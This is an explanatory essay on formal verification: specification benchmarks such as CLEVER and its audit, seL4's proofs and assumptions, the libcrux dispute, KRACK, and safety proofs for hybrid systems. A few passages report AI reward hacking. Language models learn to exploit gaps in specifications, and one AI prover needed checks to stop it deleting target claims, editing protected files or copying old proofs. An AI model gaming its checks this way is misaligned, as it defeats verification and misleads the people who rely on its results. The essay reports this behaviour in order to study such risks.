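Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *CLEVER*, a benchmark of 161 problems. The AI system has to write a specification from an English description, then prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. This is meant to rule out a flaw in an earlier benchmark, where some machine-written specifications were so weak that a program could satisfy them by always returning zero. Annotators took an average of 25 minutes to write each specification for *CLEVER* and another 15 to review each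 other's. No system proved equivalence for more than 3 of the 161 specifications, and the systems of the time could solve only one problem from start to finish.

A system that fails this test may have written a bad specification, or a good one but failed to find the proof. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They worked in Rocq, another proof assistant, and judged a specification on particular inputs and outputs. In one problem, the program must sort every third element of a list and leave the others where they are. As with an ordinary sort, the specification must require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Otherwise a program could satisfy it by writing zeros in every third place.

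Each problem came with about 756 correct input-output pairs. The researchers also made small changes to a correct program, ran the altered versions, and kept ten wrong outputs. A specification passed if a language model could prove that the specification accepted every correct pair and could not prove that it accepted any of the wrong outputs. The best system, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 of 164 problems (28%). More than a fifth of its specifications did not compile.

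But specifications written and reviewed by experts passed only 30.49% of the time when the same system did the proofs. Unless most of those specifications are wrong too, the test measures skill at proving as much as the quality of the specification. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a successful proof is good evidence that a specification is correct, while a failed one is ambiguous. The score of 28.05% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system wrote a correct specification, though it is useful for comparing systems.

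### Half the answer key was wrong

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reran the CLEVER benchmark to test newer AI agents and ended up auditing the benchmark as well. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, could use Lean, read its error messages and try again. Over three runs, Claude proved its specification equivalent to the human one on 67 of the 161 problems. When the agents failed, they had to explain why, and very often they blamed the human specification.

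They were usually right. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications for 80 of the 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues sent all the findings to CLEVER's creators, who reviewed and accepted every one.

Of the 80 problems, 48 contained mistakes in expressing an idea in Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, a specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list might say "If the list has at least one number, the output is the largest", which allows any output for an empty list. Replacing this with "The list has at least one number, and the output is the largest" makes the specification false for an empty list whatever the function returns, so no program can meet it. In another 12 problems, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from what the writer had intended. In 21, the writer had misinterpreted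 the English description.

Two further problems turned out to require solving open questions in mathematics. One asks for a program that returns the *n*th prime Fibonacci number. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such numbers, so nobody can prove that the program has an answer for every *n*.

The audit also gives the best evidence on who notices a wrong specification. The agents wrote programs for the human specifications and tried to prove them correct, as in ordinary verification, but this exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Claude flagged the specification on 44 problems, but on 34 others with a flawed specification it produced a program and a valid proof that the program met the specification. This happened more often when the flaw made the specification weaker. The agents caught more flawed specifications by comparing each one with another written independently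 from the same English description. In its first round of comparisons, Claude found fault with the human specification on 66 problems.

Even the comparison could go wrong. Let P(*f*, *x*) mean that program *f* behaves correctly on input *x* according to one specification, and Q(*f*, *x*) the same for the other. CLEVER asked for a proof that:

> for every program *f*, P(*f*, *x*) holds for all *x* if and only if Q(*f*, *x*) holds for all *x*.

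Suppose specifications P and Q each contain a mistake that makes them impossible to meet on the empty list. Then no program satisfies either one for all inputs. Both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every program, so the statement is true even if P and Q disagree about every other list. Claude proved two empty equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring either that P and Q agree on each input separately or that an actual program be given that meets each specification.

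The agents judged that Claude wrote at least one defensible specification for 159 of the 161 problems (98.8%). Sosso and colleagues inspected these verdicts and found them reliable, but an AI system was still judging its own work. The evidence is firmer for the 80 problems where the audit found nothing wrong with the human-written reference. Claude wrote a specification that it could prove equivalent to the reference for 65 of these (81%). The problems are all single functions from a well-known programming test, so success on larger systems may be much lower. For short, well-described functions, though, current systems seem to write specifications at least as well as the people who wrote the reference specifications.

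Hardware engineers face a similar problem on a larger scale. They write requirements for a chip as *assertions*, short temporal formulas that a simulator or formal tool checks against the design. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes many attempts to have language models write assertions. The task is difficult because the necessary information is scattered over prose, tables and timing diagrams, and each assertion has to refer to the right signals in the right clock cycle. The survey warns that an assertion may pass every available check and still not capture what the designer meant.

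### Ways to check a specification

Errors in a specification can survive review by a second person. CLEVER's annotators had somebody else read their specifications, and half were still arguably wrong. Review is still necessary, because only a person can decide what people want, but it needs support.

One way to check a specification is to test it, much as one would test a program. Somebody lists some inputs with correct and incorrect outputs, and checks that the specification accepts the correct ones and rejects the rest. For the sort, a specification that doesn't count copies would wrongly accept [1, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3]. A computer can also generate thousands of examples at random, a technique called *fuzzing*. But tests cover only the cases tried. Before the audit of CLEVER, other researchers' automated tests had flagged 18 of its specifications as defective, far fewer than the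 agents later found.

*Mutation* automatically generates wrong outputs to test a specification against. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and someone checks whether the specification rejects the changed versions. If it accepts one that gives wrong answers, it is too weak. This works best for errors that are close to a correct program. A small change to a correct sorting function may never produce a function that always returns an empty list, so a specification can reject every changed version and still accept that function.

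Another approach is to prove consequences that should follow from the specification. For example, one can prove from the full sorting specification that the output is as long as the input. If the specification says only that the output is in order, this proof fails, and the failure shows what is missing. Trying to prove that each input has exactly one acceptable output is even more informative. This proof succeeds for whole numbers but fails for employees sorted by age, because two employees of the same age can appear in either order. One can also rule out impossible assumptions and requirements by proving that at least one input satisfies the assumptions and at least one program meets the specification. But whoever checks the specification has to think of the right consequences to prove, and someone who never thought about ties is unlikely to look for them.

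If people already trust an existing program, the specification can be that the new program gives the same answers. For example, a slow, simple sorting program makes a good reference for a fast, complicated one. But any mistake in the old program then becomes part of the specification, and for a new kind of product there may be no old program.

Engineers make more progress when they compare several imperfect sources with one another. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes how his group did this for SPIR-V, an industry-standard language for programs that run on graphics chips. The official rules about how such programs may branch and loop were complicated, ambiguous and sometimes not what their designers had intended. The group wrote a formal version as best they could and compared it with the official text, several test suites, an existing checking tool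 and the opinions of experts at Google, since any disagreement meant that at least one of these sources was wrong.

After many rounds they found a simpler way to state the rules, which the official specification adopted. They also corrected errors in the tests and the checking tool. Their software explored examples only up to a limited size, but all the problems they found showed up in fairly small examples, and larger ones revealed nothing new. The method depends on sources with different mistakes. If the text, the tests and the experts had all shared a misconception, there would have been no disagreement to reveal it.

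Another way to help reviewers is to ask them easier questions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare AI systems on mathematics that is too hard for people to mark. One AI system answers a question, another looks for an error, and a person judges only the alleged error, for example whether a counterexample refutes a step. The critic can also object that the question is ambiguous or contradictory. Marro and colleagues did not apply this method to specifications, but it would work well there, because somebody who cannot read temporal logic can still say whether a specification should allow a reply after ten years. They acknowledge that an answer may be wrong even if nobody finds a valid objection, and the same would be true of a specification.

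### Requirements that can be reused

These checks take effort, but some of the work can be reused because almost all software shares certain requirements. One is *memory safety*, which means roughly that a program never reads or writes memory it is not allowed to use. Experts can work out the definition of such a requirement once, and others can then apply it to their own programs.

Donaldson's earlier project GPUVerify was built around a requirement of this sort, that a program have no data races. Thousands of threads may run the same program at once on a graphics chip. A *data race* occurs when two threads use the same place in memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. This definition doesn't depend on what the program is for, so the team could build a highly automatic tool without asking each programmer to specify the program's results. But a program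 with no data races may still draw the wrong picture.

Equivalence is reusable in the same way. "The optimised program gives the same results as the original" is a complete specification for an optimisation, whatever the original does. Donaldson is now working on verified software for running large language models. A language model calculates its next word using a precise mathematical function, so he can aim to prove that a heavily optimised version computes the same function. The proof would not show that the words are true or harmless, which is much harder to specify.

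Requirements such as "the car drives safely" are at the other extreme, with no existing definition to reuse. Somebody has to decide how close is too close, what the car may assume about a pedestrian at the kerb, and whether it may cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist. A car that never moves would meet many of the obvious requirements, just as the empty list meets the obvious requirement for a sort. A programmer can easily recognise a badly sorted list, but experienced drivers may disagree about whether a manoeuvre was safe, so even the examples for testing a specification are open to dispute.

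Most commercial software, such as the French railways' payroll, lies somewhere in between. People can usually say what the right answer is in a given case, but the rules are specific to one employer.

### The bottleneck

Researchers have long regarded specification as an obstacle in its own right. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, say that the effort of turning ambiguous requirements into precise specifications holds back the adoption of formal verification. Yang and colleagues write that producing the specification often takes more effort than verifying the program. Donaldson quotes an older claim by Hall that "the mathematics for specification is easy" and within reach of any practising engineer, but Donaldson has found writing specifications harder than that. The two views are partly compatible, since the sorting specification uses only counting and comparing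 but still took three attempts.

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes a more serious bottleneck. Dantas and colleagues study a pipeline in which a language model writes code, gets it to compile, finds invariants and passes the result to an automated solver. If each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the four stages together take 4/δ. With a success rate of one half, that is eight attempts. None of the stages checks whether the specification is right. If the specification for a sorting function required only an ordered output, the pipeline would certify a function that always returns an empty list as readily as one that really sorts. If no program can meet the specification, the last stage can never succeed, so the formula does not apply.

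Weak specifications are also a bigger problem when AI systems write the code than when people do. A person told to write a sorting program will normally write one even if the formal specification has a gap, but the language models that Tan trained learned to exploit such gaps.

On the other hand, there is a good case that AI will make it easier to get specifications right. The agents in the CLEVER audit found errors that human authors and reviewers had missed, and they backed their claims with arguments or counterexamples that people could check. Agents can also write five versions of a specification where an engineer would have had time for one, and look for inputs on which the versions give different results. Most of the remedies above are tedious, so people skip them. Donaldson expects AI to make formal methods practical on a much larger scale, but he adds that a proof checker cannot catch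 a mistake in a specification, and he urges special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof. If the same system writes both, it may carry one misunderstanding of the task through the specification, the program and the proof, which would then all be consistent with each other.

Even a skilled writer can struggle to write the right specification when the English description is incomplete or ambiguous. On 13 CLEVER problems, the human specification was sound and Claude's were defensible, but they were based on different interpretations of the English. The differences usually concerned inputs at the edge of what the description covered. Sosso and colleagues tried to resolve this by asking Claude for all the reasonable interpretations of each problem where it had not yet matched the reference specification. Claude wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems, but only 15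 of them, covering 11 problems, were provably equivalent to the reference. Part of the failure arose because many of the references were wrong, and the rest because the English description did not contain the answer. An AI system can point out that nobody has specified what a function should do with an empty list, but someone who knows what the function is for still has to decide.

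## When formally verified software fails, what has failed?

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) Every other program depends on it, so a single bug there can expose the whole machine. Its developers completed a proof of its C code in 2009, and people have used it in real systems for over a decade, so there is now some evidence about how verified software fares outside the laboratory.

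### What the seL4 proof covers

Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that the kernel's first version was small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the system were correct.

Later proofs extended the seL4 proof to machine code and security properties. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code does what the C code does, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the specification keeps programs apart: one program cannot change another's data without authorisation, cut it off from its resources, or read its secrets. These properties depend on how the system is configured. If two programs have permission to write to each other's memory, seL4 allows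 this. The work has taken tens of person-years, according to Ahn and colleagues, and the proof now contains more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists the code that the proofs trust without verifying it, including about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs assume that the processor's caches have no effect on what the kernel does, and that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets hardware such as a network card write to memory without going through the processor and so possibly overwrite the kernel. For the part of the argument about how the kernel reaches its own memory, the team admits that the proof assistant does not force them to list every necessary condition, so readers have to trust that the team thought of them all.

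The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in versions without a proof, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every kind of unverified code that the verified versions rely on.

The count of zero is the project's own, and it is less surprising than it looks. The proof rules out any difference between the code and its specification unless something in the trusted base is wrong, and a mistake in the specification does not count as a functional correctness defect. So the record is mostly evidence that no flaw in Isabelle or in the team's mathematical account of C has led to an error that people noticed. Comparing the verified code with the unverified parts is more informative, because the same project produced both.

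### Secrets that leak through timing

The Spectre attacks, made public in January 2018, tested the assumptions about hardware. A modern processor guesses which way a program will branch and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can find out what is there by timing later reads.

*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of two programs, S and T, that share a cache. When T uses some part of memory, the cache makes room by dropping data that belonged to S. S then reads its own data again, and a slow read reveals which part of memory T used. This leaks T's secret even though the operating system has kept the two programs' memory strictly separate.

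Spectre did not refute any theorem about seL4. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, and the project states in its list of assumptions that this is known to be false. The theorem covers information that the kernel stores, not how long operations take. The project was honest about this limit, but an encryption key can still leak through timing.

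Ge, Yarom and colleagues designed a defence called time protection, built it into seL4, and measured its effectiveness and performance overhead on x86 and Arm processors. The system gives each program its own share of the large cache. It wipes the smaller caches whenever it switches between programs, then waits until a fixed time so that the length of the wipe leaks no information.

Proving that this works has been harder. Sison describes the team's original plan to have the abstract model record every address that the kernel touches while serving a program, prove that these addresses all belong to that program's share, and then carry the result down to the C code. However, the C code touches addresses that the abstract model does not mention. Many existing proofs also broke because they relied on certain operations changing nothing, and those operations now changed the record. The record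 changed in more than 125 places, and more than 685 breakages remained after the team had repaired others.

A single extra record in the model broke hundreds of steps, which is the fragility that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had warned of. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists time protection and the multicore version as work in progress.

### Attacking a helicopter

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, hired people to try to break an operating system, since ordinary users don't. Its HACMS programme rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers used seL4 to put existing software into separate compartments, so that a break-in to one would not spread, rather than trying to verify everything on board. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, calls this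 approach an "incremental cyber retrofit".

In the helicopter trial, the attackers started with full control of an onboard Linux system that handled the camera. They could crash it, but they could not break out of its compartment or interfere with the flight controls. Giving attackers this head start is a much better test than years of normal use. Still, the trial was short, and it tested isolation, which is what seL4 is good at. An attacker could feed the helicopter false position signals without breaking out of a compartment.

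### Bugs next to the proof

The best controlled comparison involves compilers. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since any difference meant at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

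The seL4 project quotes findings about CompCert, a verified compiler, from researchers who tested compilers with a tool called Csmith. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong machine code, despite about six years of processor time. It had none of the errors they found in the optimising stages of every other compiler. Earlier versions of CompCert did have bugs, in parts that the proof did not cover. The researchers used the same tool on verified and unverified compilers, so insufficient testing of CompCert does not explain the difference.

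*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems, each running on several networked computers. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for example in routines that handle the network or disk.

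Cryptographic libraries show the same pattern over a longer period. Karthikeyan Bhargavan helped to build HACL*, a verified library with code in Firefox and Linux, and later co-founded Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reports that HACL*'s 245,000 lines of verified source produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. Another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect this code to particular platforms. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the connecting code, such as errors in byte order, even though that code is little more than 1% of the total. Bhargavan gives no exact number of bugs, so we can't compute a rate.

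A small piece of unverified code can do a lot of damage. Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, used a special instruction on some Arm processors and an unverified substitute on processors without it. GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) reports that the substitute passed the wrong arguments, which corrupted the results of SHA-3, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint. The library's encryption and signature code relied on those results, so it produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, regardless of what anyone had proved about that code.

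### A step missing from the model

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that worked even though researchers had proved the protocol it attacked secure. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. The proof showed that an outsider cannot learn this key, and KRACK did not contradict that.

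An attacker blocks the last message a phone sends while agreeing on a key with an access point. The access point receives no reply, so it resends its previous message, and the phone installs the same key again. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. Once they repeat, the attacker can decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The system model used in the proof covered the agreement on a key but left out its installation. The proof was done by hand, but checking it with a proof assistant would not have exposed the omission.

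A model can also differ from the program it describes. Amazon's Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees may open a file. Its engineers wrote a specification in Lean and proved properties of it, but the program in use is written in Rust. Tan notes that they rigorously test the Lean version against the Rust one. Each test gives both versions the same rules and request and checks that their answers match. Testing can't prove that the two always agree, so the properties proved in Lean are not mathematically certain to hold for the Rust program. However, this approach lets Amazon write the production code for speed and keep checking it against the model as both change.

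### The libcrux dispute

In 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, of the security firm Symbolic Software, challenged Cryspen's claims about libcrux. Some of the criticism names CE Labs instead, because Cryspen moved its cryptographic engineering to that new company in June (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter in hpke-rs run past its largest value and restart from zero, repeating numbers that must be unique, much as in KRACK.

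The other four were in specifications and proofs. After the first findings, Bhargavan wrote that no bugs had yet been found in the verified code, and that he would be very interested to hear of one that verification should have caught. In response, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reported three errors, all concerning ML-KEM, a key-agreement standard designed to withstand quantum computers.

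One error was in rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens them to *d* bits before sending them. To expand a shortened number *y*, the recipient multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. A computer can round a division this way by adding half the divisor first and then rounding down. The two formulas were:

> Standard: (3329 × *y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down
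>
> Specification: (3329 × *y* + 1664) / 2^*d*, rounded down

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It is right for the shortening function, which divides by 3,329, but the author had used it in both functions. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0. The two formulas disagree on every input when *d* is 1, 4, 5 or 10. Symbolic Software writes that they also do so when *d* is 11, but in that case both turn 0 into 0.

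The second error added two polynomials in different representations, which is like adding a sound wave to a list of frequencies. The third was a false lemma that every number from 0 to 4,095 fits in a single bit. Somebody had copied it from a function for which it was true.

In the first two cases, the Rust code that people ran was correct and only the specification was wrong. An honest attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake, because code that computes the right answer does not meet a specification that requires a wrong one. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to argue that finished proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

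Nobody noticed because the proofs did not run. F*, the verification language Cryspen used, lets a user *admit* a module, accepting its claims without checking them. The project's build files admitted the relevant modules. They admitted the one with the false lemma because checking it was slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned this check on. The project's documentation nevertheless listed that module as verified for correctness, while a comment at the top of the same file described its status as "Lax".

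Bhargavan had said that not all of libcrux was verified and that Cryspen was revising its documentation. But he also wrote that every proposed change to the code must pass verification again before it is merged, which does not fit with what Symbolic Software found in the build files. His claim about the verified code is defensible only in the sense that these three errors did not make the running program compute anything wrong. A module isn't verified if no machine has checked its proof, but a customer who read the documentation would have believed that it was.

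Symbolic Software has an interest in the dispute, and its posts are often hostile. However, it gives file names, line numbers and worked examples, so others can check most of its technical claims. Cryspen fixed two further errors that the firm reported in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. In one, a required check on the size of part of a signature had no effect. Symbolic Software (2026) records the fixes on 4 March, with credit to the person who found the errors.

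The fourth error in Kobeissi's second group is more worrying than the first three. To verify fast Intel code, the libcrux team had to assume how certain processor instructions behave, and they described a multiplication instruction incorrectly. Running every proof might not have revealed this error, because a false assumption can help a proof succeed. The wrong rounding constant, by contrast, would have made a proof fail.

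Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Amazon handled them differently, with systematic documentation, proofs that run automatically after changes, and clear statements of what the proofs cover. These measures take little work compared with the proofs.

### When the tools are wrong

Libcrux also depends on hax, a tool that translates Rust into F*. If the translation changes the meaning of the code, the proof is about a different program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five examples built to show that this can happen. In each, the Rust code compiled, passed its functional tests and went through hax without a warning, but contained a security gap. In some, the F* version behaved differently from the Rust. Hax also lets programmers add assumptions without proving them.

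Kobeissi wrote these examples on purpose, so they provide little evidence of how often such errors occur by accident. Like the Collatz bug in Lean's kernel, they matter most when whoever supplies the code or proof might cheat, as an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might.

Cryptographers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, so that nobody can learn the key by timing the code. Bhargavan warns that a clever compiler may turn such code into a version that branches on the secret. The program still computes the right answers, so a proof of functional correctness still holds. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled version of libcrux is free of such leaks.

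### What did the proofs add?

In these cases from real use, nobody found a running program that violated a specification it had actually been machine-checked against. The failures were in the specification, the system model, the surrounding code, the tools or the hardware. This is roughly what a proof is supposed to guarantee, so it would be more interesting to know how many errors the proofs prevented that testing would have missed.

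Two recent projects suggest that the answer varies. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes how a Rust version of SHA-3 was verified for Microsoft's library SymCrypt. One function writes its output in three stages: any bytes left over from an unfinished 8-byte block, then whole blocks, then the remaining bytes. The second stage always wrote from the beginning of the output, overwriting any bytes from the first stage. This did no harm when a program read all its output in one call, because there was no unfinished block. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA read output over several calls and could receive wrong bytes. The proof, which has to cover every possible starting point, exposed the bug. The SymCrypt team also found it independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

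*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign to verify the code that comes with the Rust language. The campaign found no previously unknown memory safety vulnerabilities, which the paper attributes to Rust's existing tests and analysis tools. It did find wrong results from some shift operations, missing safety annotations and misleading documentation. According to the paper, the main value of the work is the guarantee rather than the bugs found. That is reasonable, though a guarantee is worth less if good tests had already removed almost all the bugs it rules out.

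A proof is more valuable when attackers search harder than testers did. Tan reports Anthropic's claim that its AI system Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Most of seL4's record predates such attackers. They can't invalidate a valid proof, but they can search the start-up code, the device drivers and the proof's assumptions much more thoroughly than people have.

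The record also comes from an unusual sample. seL4 has about 10,000 verified lines, and its developers kept it small partly so they could verify it. Encryption algorithms have published standards, and the meaning of the source program can serve as a compiler's specification. Very careful people wrote all of this software, and they might have made few mistakes even without proofs. The Csmith experiment ruled out a difference in testing effort but couldn't rule out a difference in the programmers. So the low number of bugs in these systems is poor evidence about what would happen if somebody verified a hospital's booking system.

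AI may soon provide a broader sample of verified software, at least in cryptography. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, without changing its executable code. This took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in language model fees. Those figures don't include writing the specification, because the system started with a statement of what each public function must do and a trusted set of mathematical facts. Its developers added checks to stop the AI from deleting the claims it was supposed to prove, editing protected files or recovering an existing proof from the project's history.

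A cryptographic library announced on 28 November goes further. In Verified Garbage (2026), language models write the algorithms in assembly code for six families of processors, with proofs in Lean that the code is correct and runs in constant time. Writing in assembly avoids the problems an optimizing compiler can introduce, but the proofs depend on the developers' descriptions of six instruction sets. The xv6 project found a bug in an existing description of one of them, RISC-V. The library is too new to have a track record, and its developers call it experimental.

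## How far do proofs reach into cars, aircraft and other machines?

A proof about a program follows its instructions one at a time, but a machine also moves between instructions. A car's computer may decide ten times a second whether to brake, but the car keeps moving between decisions, and how quickly it slows down depends on the tyres and the road. A system that combines a computer's discrete decisions with continuous physical change is a *hybrid system*. The heated room was one, because the controller acted every 2 minutes while the temperature changed all the time. Trains, aircraft, robots and insulin pumps are others.

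Engineers describe a machine's motion with differential equations, which state how fast each quantity changes. If *x* is a car's position, *v* its speed and *a* its acceleration, then *x*′ = *v* and *v*′ = *a*, where the dash means "rate of change". A proof has to cover every moment of the motion, because two aircraft that are well apart at each tick of a computer's clock may still come too close between ticks.

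### No general procedure

The basic question about such a system is whether it can ever reach a forbidden state, such as a collision, from a permitted starting point. No algorithm can answer this for every hybrid system. An algorithm can always find the answer for a machine with finitely many discrete states and some clocks that all run at the same rate. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998, first presented in 1995) showed that this is no longer possible if the machine also has a single stopwatch, which it can pause and restart.

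The proof shows that such a machine can imitate a computer. Even a computer with only two counters can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will stop. A continuous quantity can store a counter of any size, for example by using the value 1/2ⁿ for the number *n*. An algorithm for reachability could therefore also determine whether the computer stops, which is impossible.

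Henzinger and colleagues also identified a class of systems that an algorithm can settle. Each quantity in these systems changes at a rate between fixed bounds, like a water level that falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. Whenever the bounds change, the quantity must also jump to a newly chosen value. Water keeps its level when the valve turns, and a car keeps its speed at the moment the driver brakes, so ordinary machines tend to fall outside the class.

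People can still verify particular machines if they supply part of the proof themselves, accept some false alarms, or tolerate a small numerical error.

### The braking car

Suppose a car is *d* metres from a stationary obstacle. At least once every *T* seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at rate *A* and braking at rate *b*. The specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, so *d* must never fall below zero. A car braking from speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop.

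The controller may always brake, but when may it accelerate? In the worst case it accelerates for the full *T* seconds before it can choose again. It then covers *Tv* + *AT*²/2 metres and reaches speed *v* + *AT*, from which it needs (*v* + *AT*)²/2*b* metres to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the rule. The car may accelerate only if:

> *v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*AT*²/2 + *Tv*) ≤ *d*

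At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with *b* = 5, *A* = 2 and *T* = 0.1, this requires 42.8 metres. The car needs 40 metres to stop from that speed, and the other 2.8 allow for the tenth of a second in which it might speed up.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a language for proving such claims, called differential dynamic logic. Its central notation is [α]P, which means that P is true after every possible run of the hybrid system α. One can write the car as a short program:

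> Either test the rule and set *a* to *A*, or set *a* to −*b*. Then follow *d*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a* for at most *T* seconds, while *v* ≥ 0. Repeat any number of times.

The program specifies when the controller is allowed to accelerate, not when it actually does. The proof therefore covers any controller that keeps to this rule, whether it accelerates rarely or at every opportunity, and even if nobody understands how it works.

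As with the heater, the proof needs an invariant. The invariant here is *v*²/2*b* ≤ *d*, which means the car can still stop in the distance it has left.

- While the car brakes, *v*²/2*b* changes at the rate −*v*. So does *d*, and the gap between them stays the same.
- While it accelerates, the rule guarantees that it can still stop at the next decision, however early that comes.

If the invariant holds at the start, it therefore always holds. Since *v*²/2*b* is never negative, *d* isn't either.

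The braking step compares rates of change without solving the differential equation, which is useful because many such equations have solutions that cannot be written as a formula. Platzer reports that the logic can prove every true invariant of a differential equation that is expressible in ordinary real-number arithmetic, and disprove every false one. A person or program still has to find the right invariant, and the arithmetic can take impractically long. His proof assistant, KeYmaera X, has a core of under 2,000 lines, but it passes questions about real numbers to Mathematica or the solver Z3. Its proofs therefore also depend on those much larger programs being correct, unless the user has their answers checked separately, which works only for problems of moderate size.

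If rain limits the car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a car with better grip. If the controller accelerates with 42.8 metres left, as its rule permits, and brakes a tenth of a second later, the car hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

With *b* = 3 in the rule, the car would have needed 70 metres before it could accelerate. An engineer could choose a value low enough for ice, say *b* = 1, but then the car would need 206 metres at the same speed, even on a dry road. The proof doesn't determine how bad a road the guarantee should cover, so somebody has to decide that.

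### Reachable sets, barriers and rounding

An engineer can have a computer work out which states the system can reach, instead of looking for an invariant by hand. The tool usually can't compute this set exactly, so it computes a larger one that is certain to contain every reachable state. If the larger set contains no forbidden state, the system is safe.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at between 5 and 6 metres per second squared. After one second its speed is between 14 and 15 metres per second, and it has travelled between 17 and 17.5 metres. A tool might store this as a box containing every combination of those values. The box includes a car that has gone only 17 metres but is still moving at 15 metres per second, which is impossible because braking hard enough to cover only 17 metres would slow the car to 14. If the tool starts the next step from this box, the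 set of impossible states can grow. Eventually it may include a collision that cannot happen, and the tool raises a false alarm. Smaller steps and shapes that fit the possible values more closely reduce this error but take more computing.

A *barrier certificate* avoids computing the set at all. It is a function *B* that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

> *B* ≤ 0 in every starting state.
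>
> *B* > 0 in every forbidden state.
>
> *B* never increases as the system moves. For motion *x*′ = *f*(*x*), this means ∇*B*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) ≤ 0.

If *B* starts at or below zero and never increases, the system cannot reach a state where *B* is positive. In a hybrid system, *B* must also stay at or below zero when the controller switches from one kind of motion to another.

For the braking car, *B* = *v*²/2*b* − *d* works, since its rate of change is exactly zero. It fails while the car accelerates, because the stopping distance grows as the remaining distance shrinks. That part of the motion needs its own function, which includes the time *t* since the last decision:

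> *B* = *v*²/2*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*(*T* − *t*)²/2 + (*T* − *t*)*v*) − *d*

This one stays constant too, and at *t* = 0 the condition *B* ≤ 0 is exactly the rule for accelerating.

Barriers are hard to find but easy to check, which again suits AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA that wants to support several kinds of certificate, including barrier functions. For systems where writing a certificate by hand is hopeless, the programme aims to train neural networks to serve as certificates while keeping the checker small.

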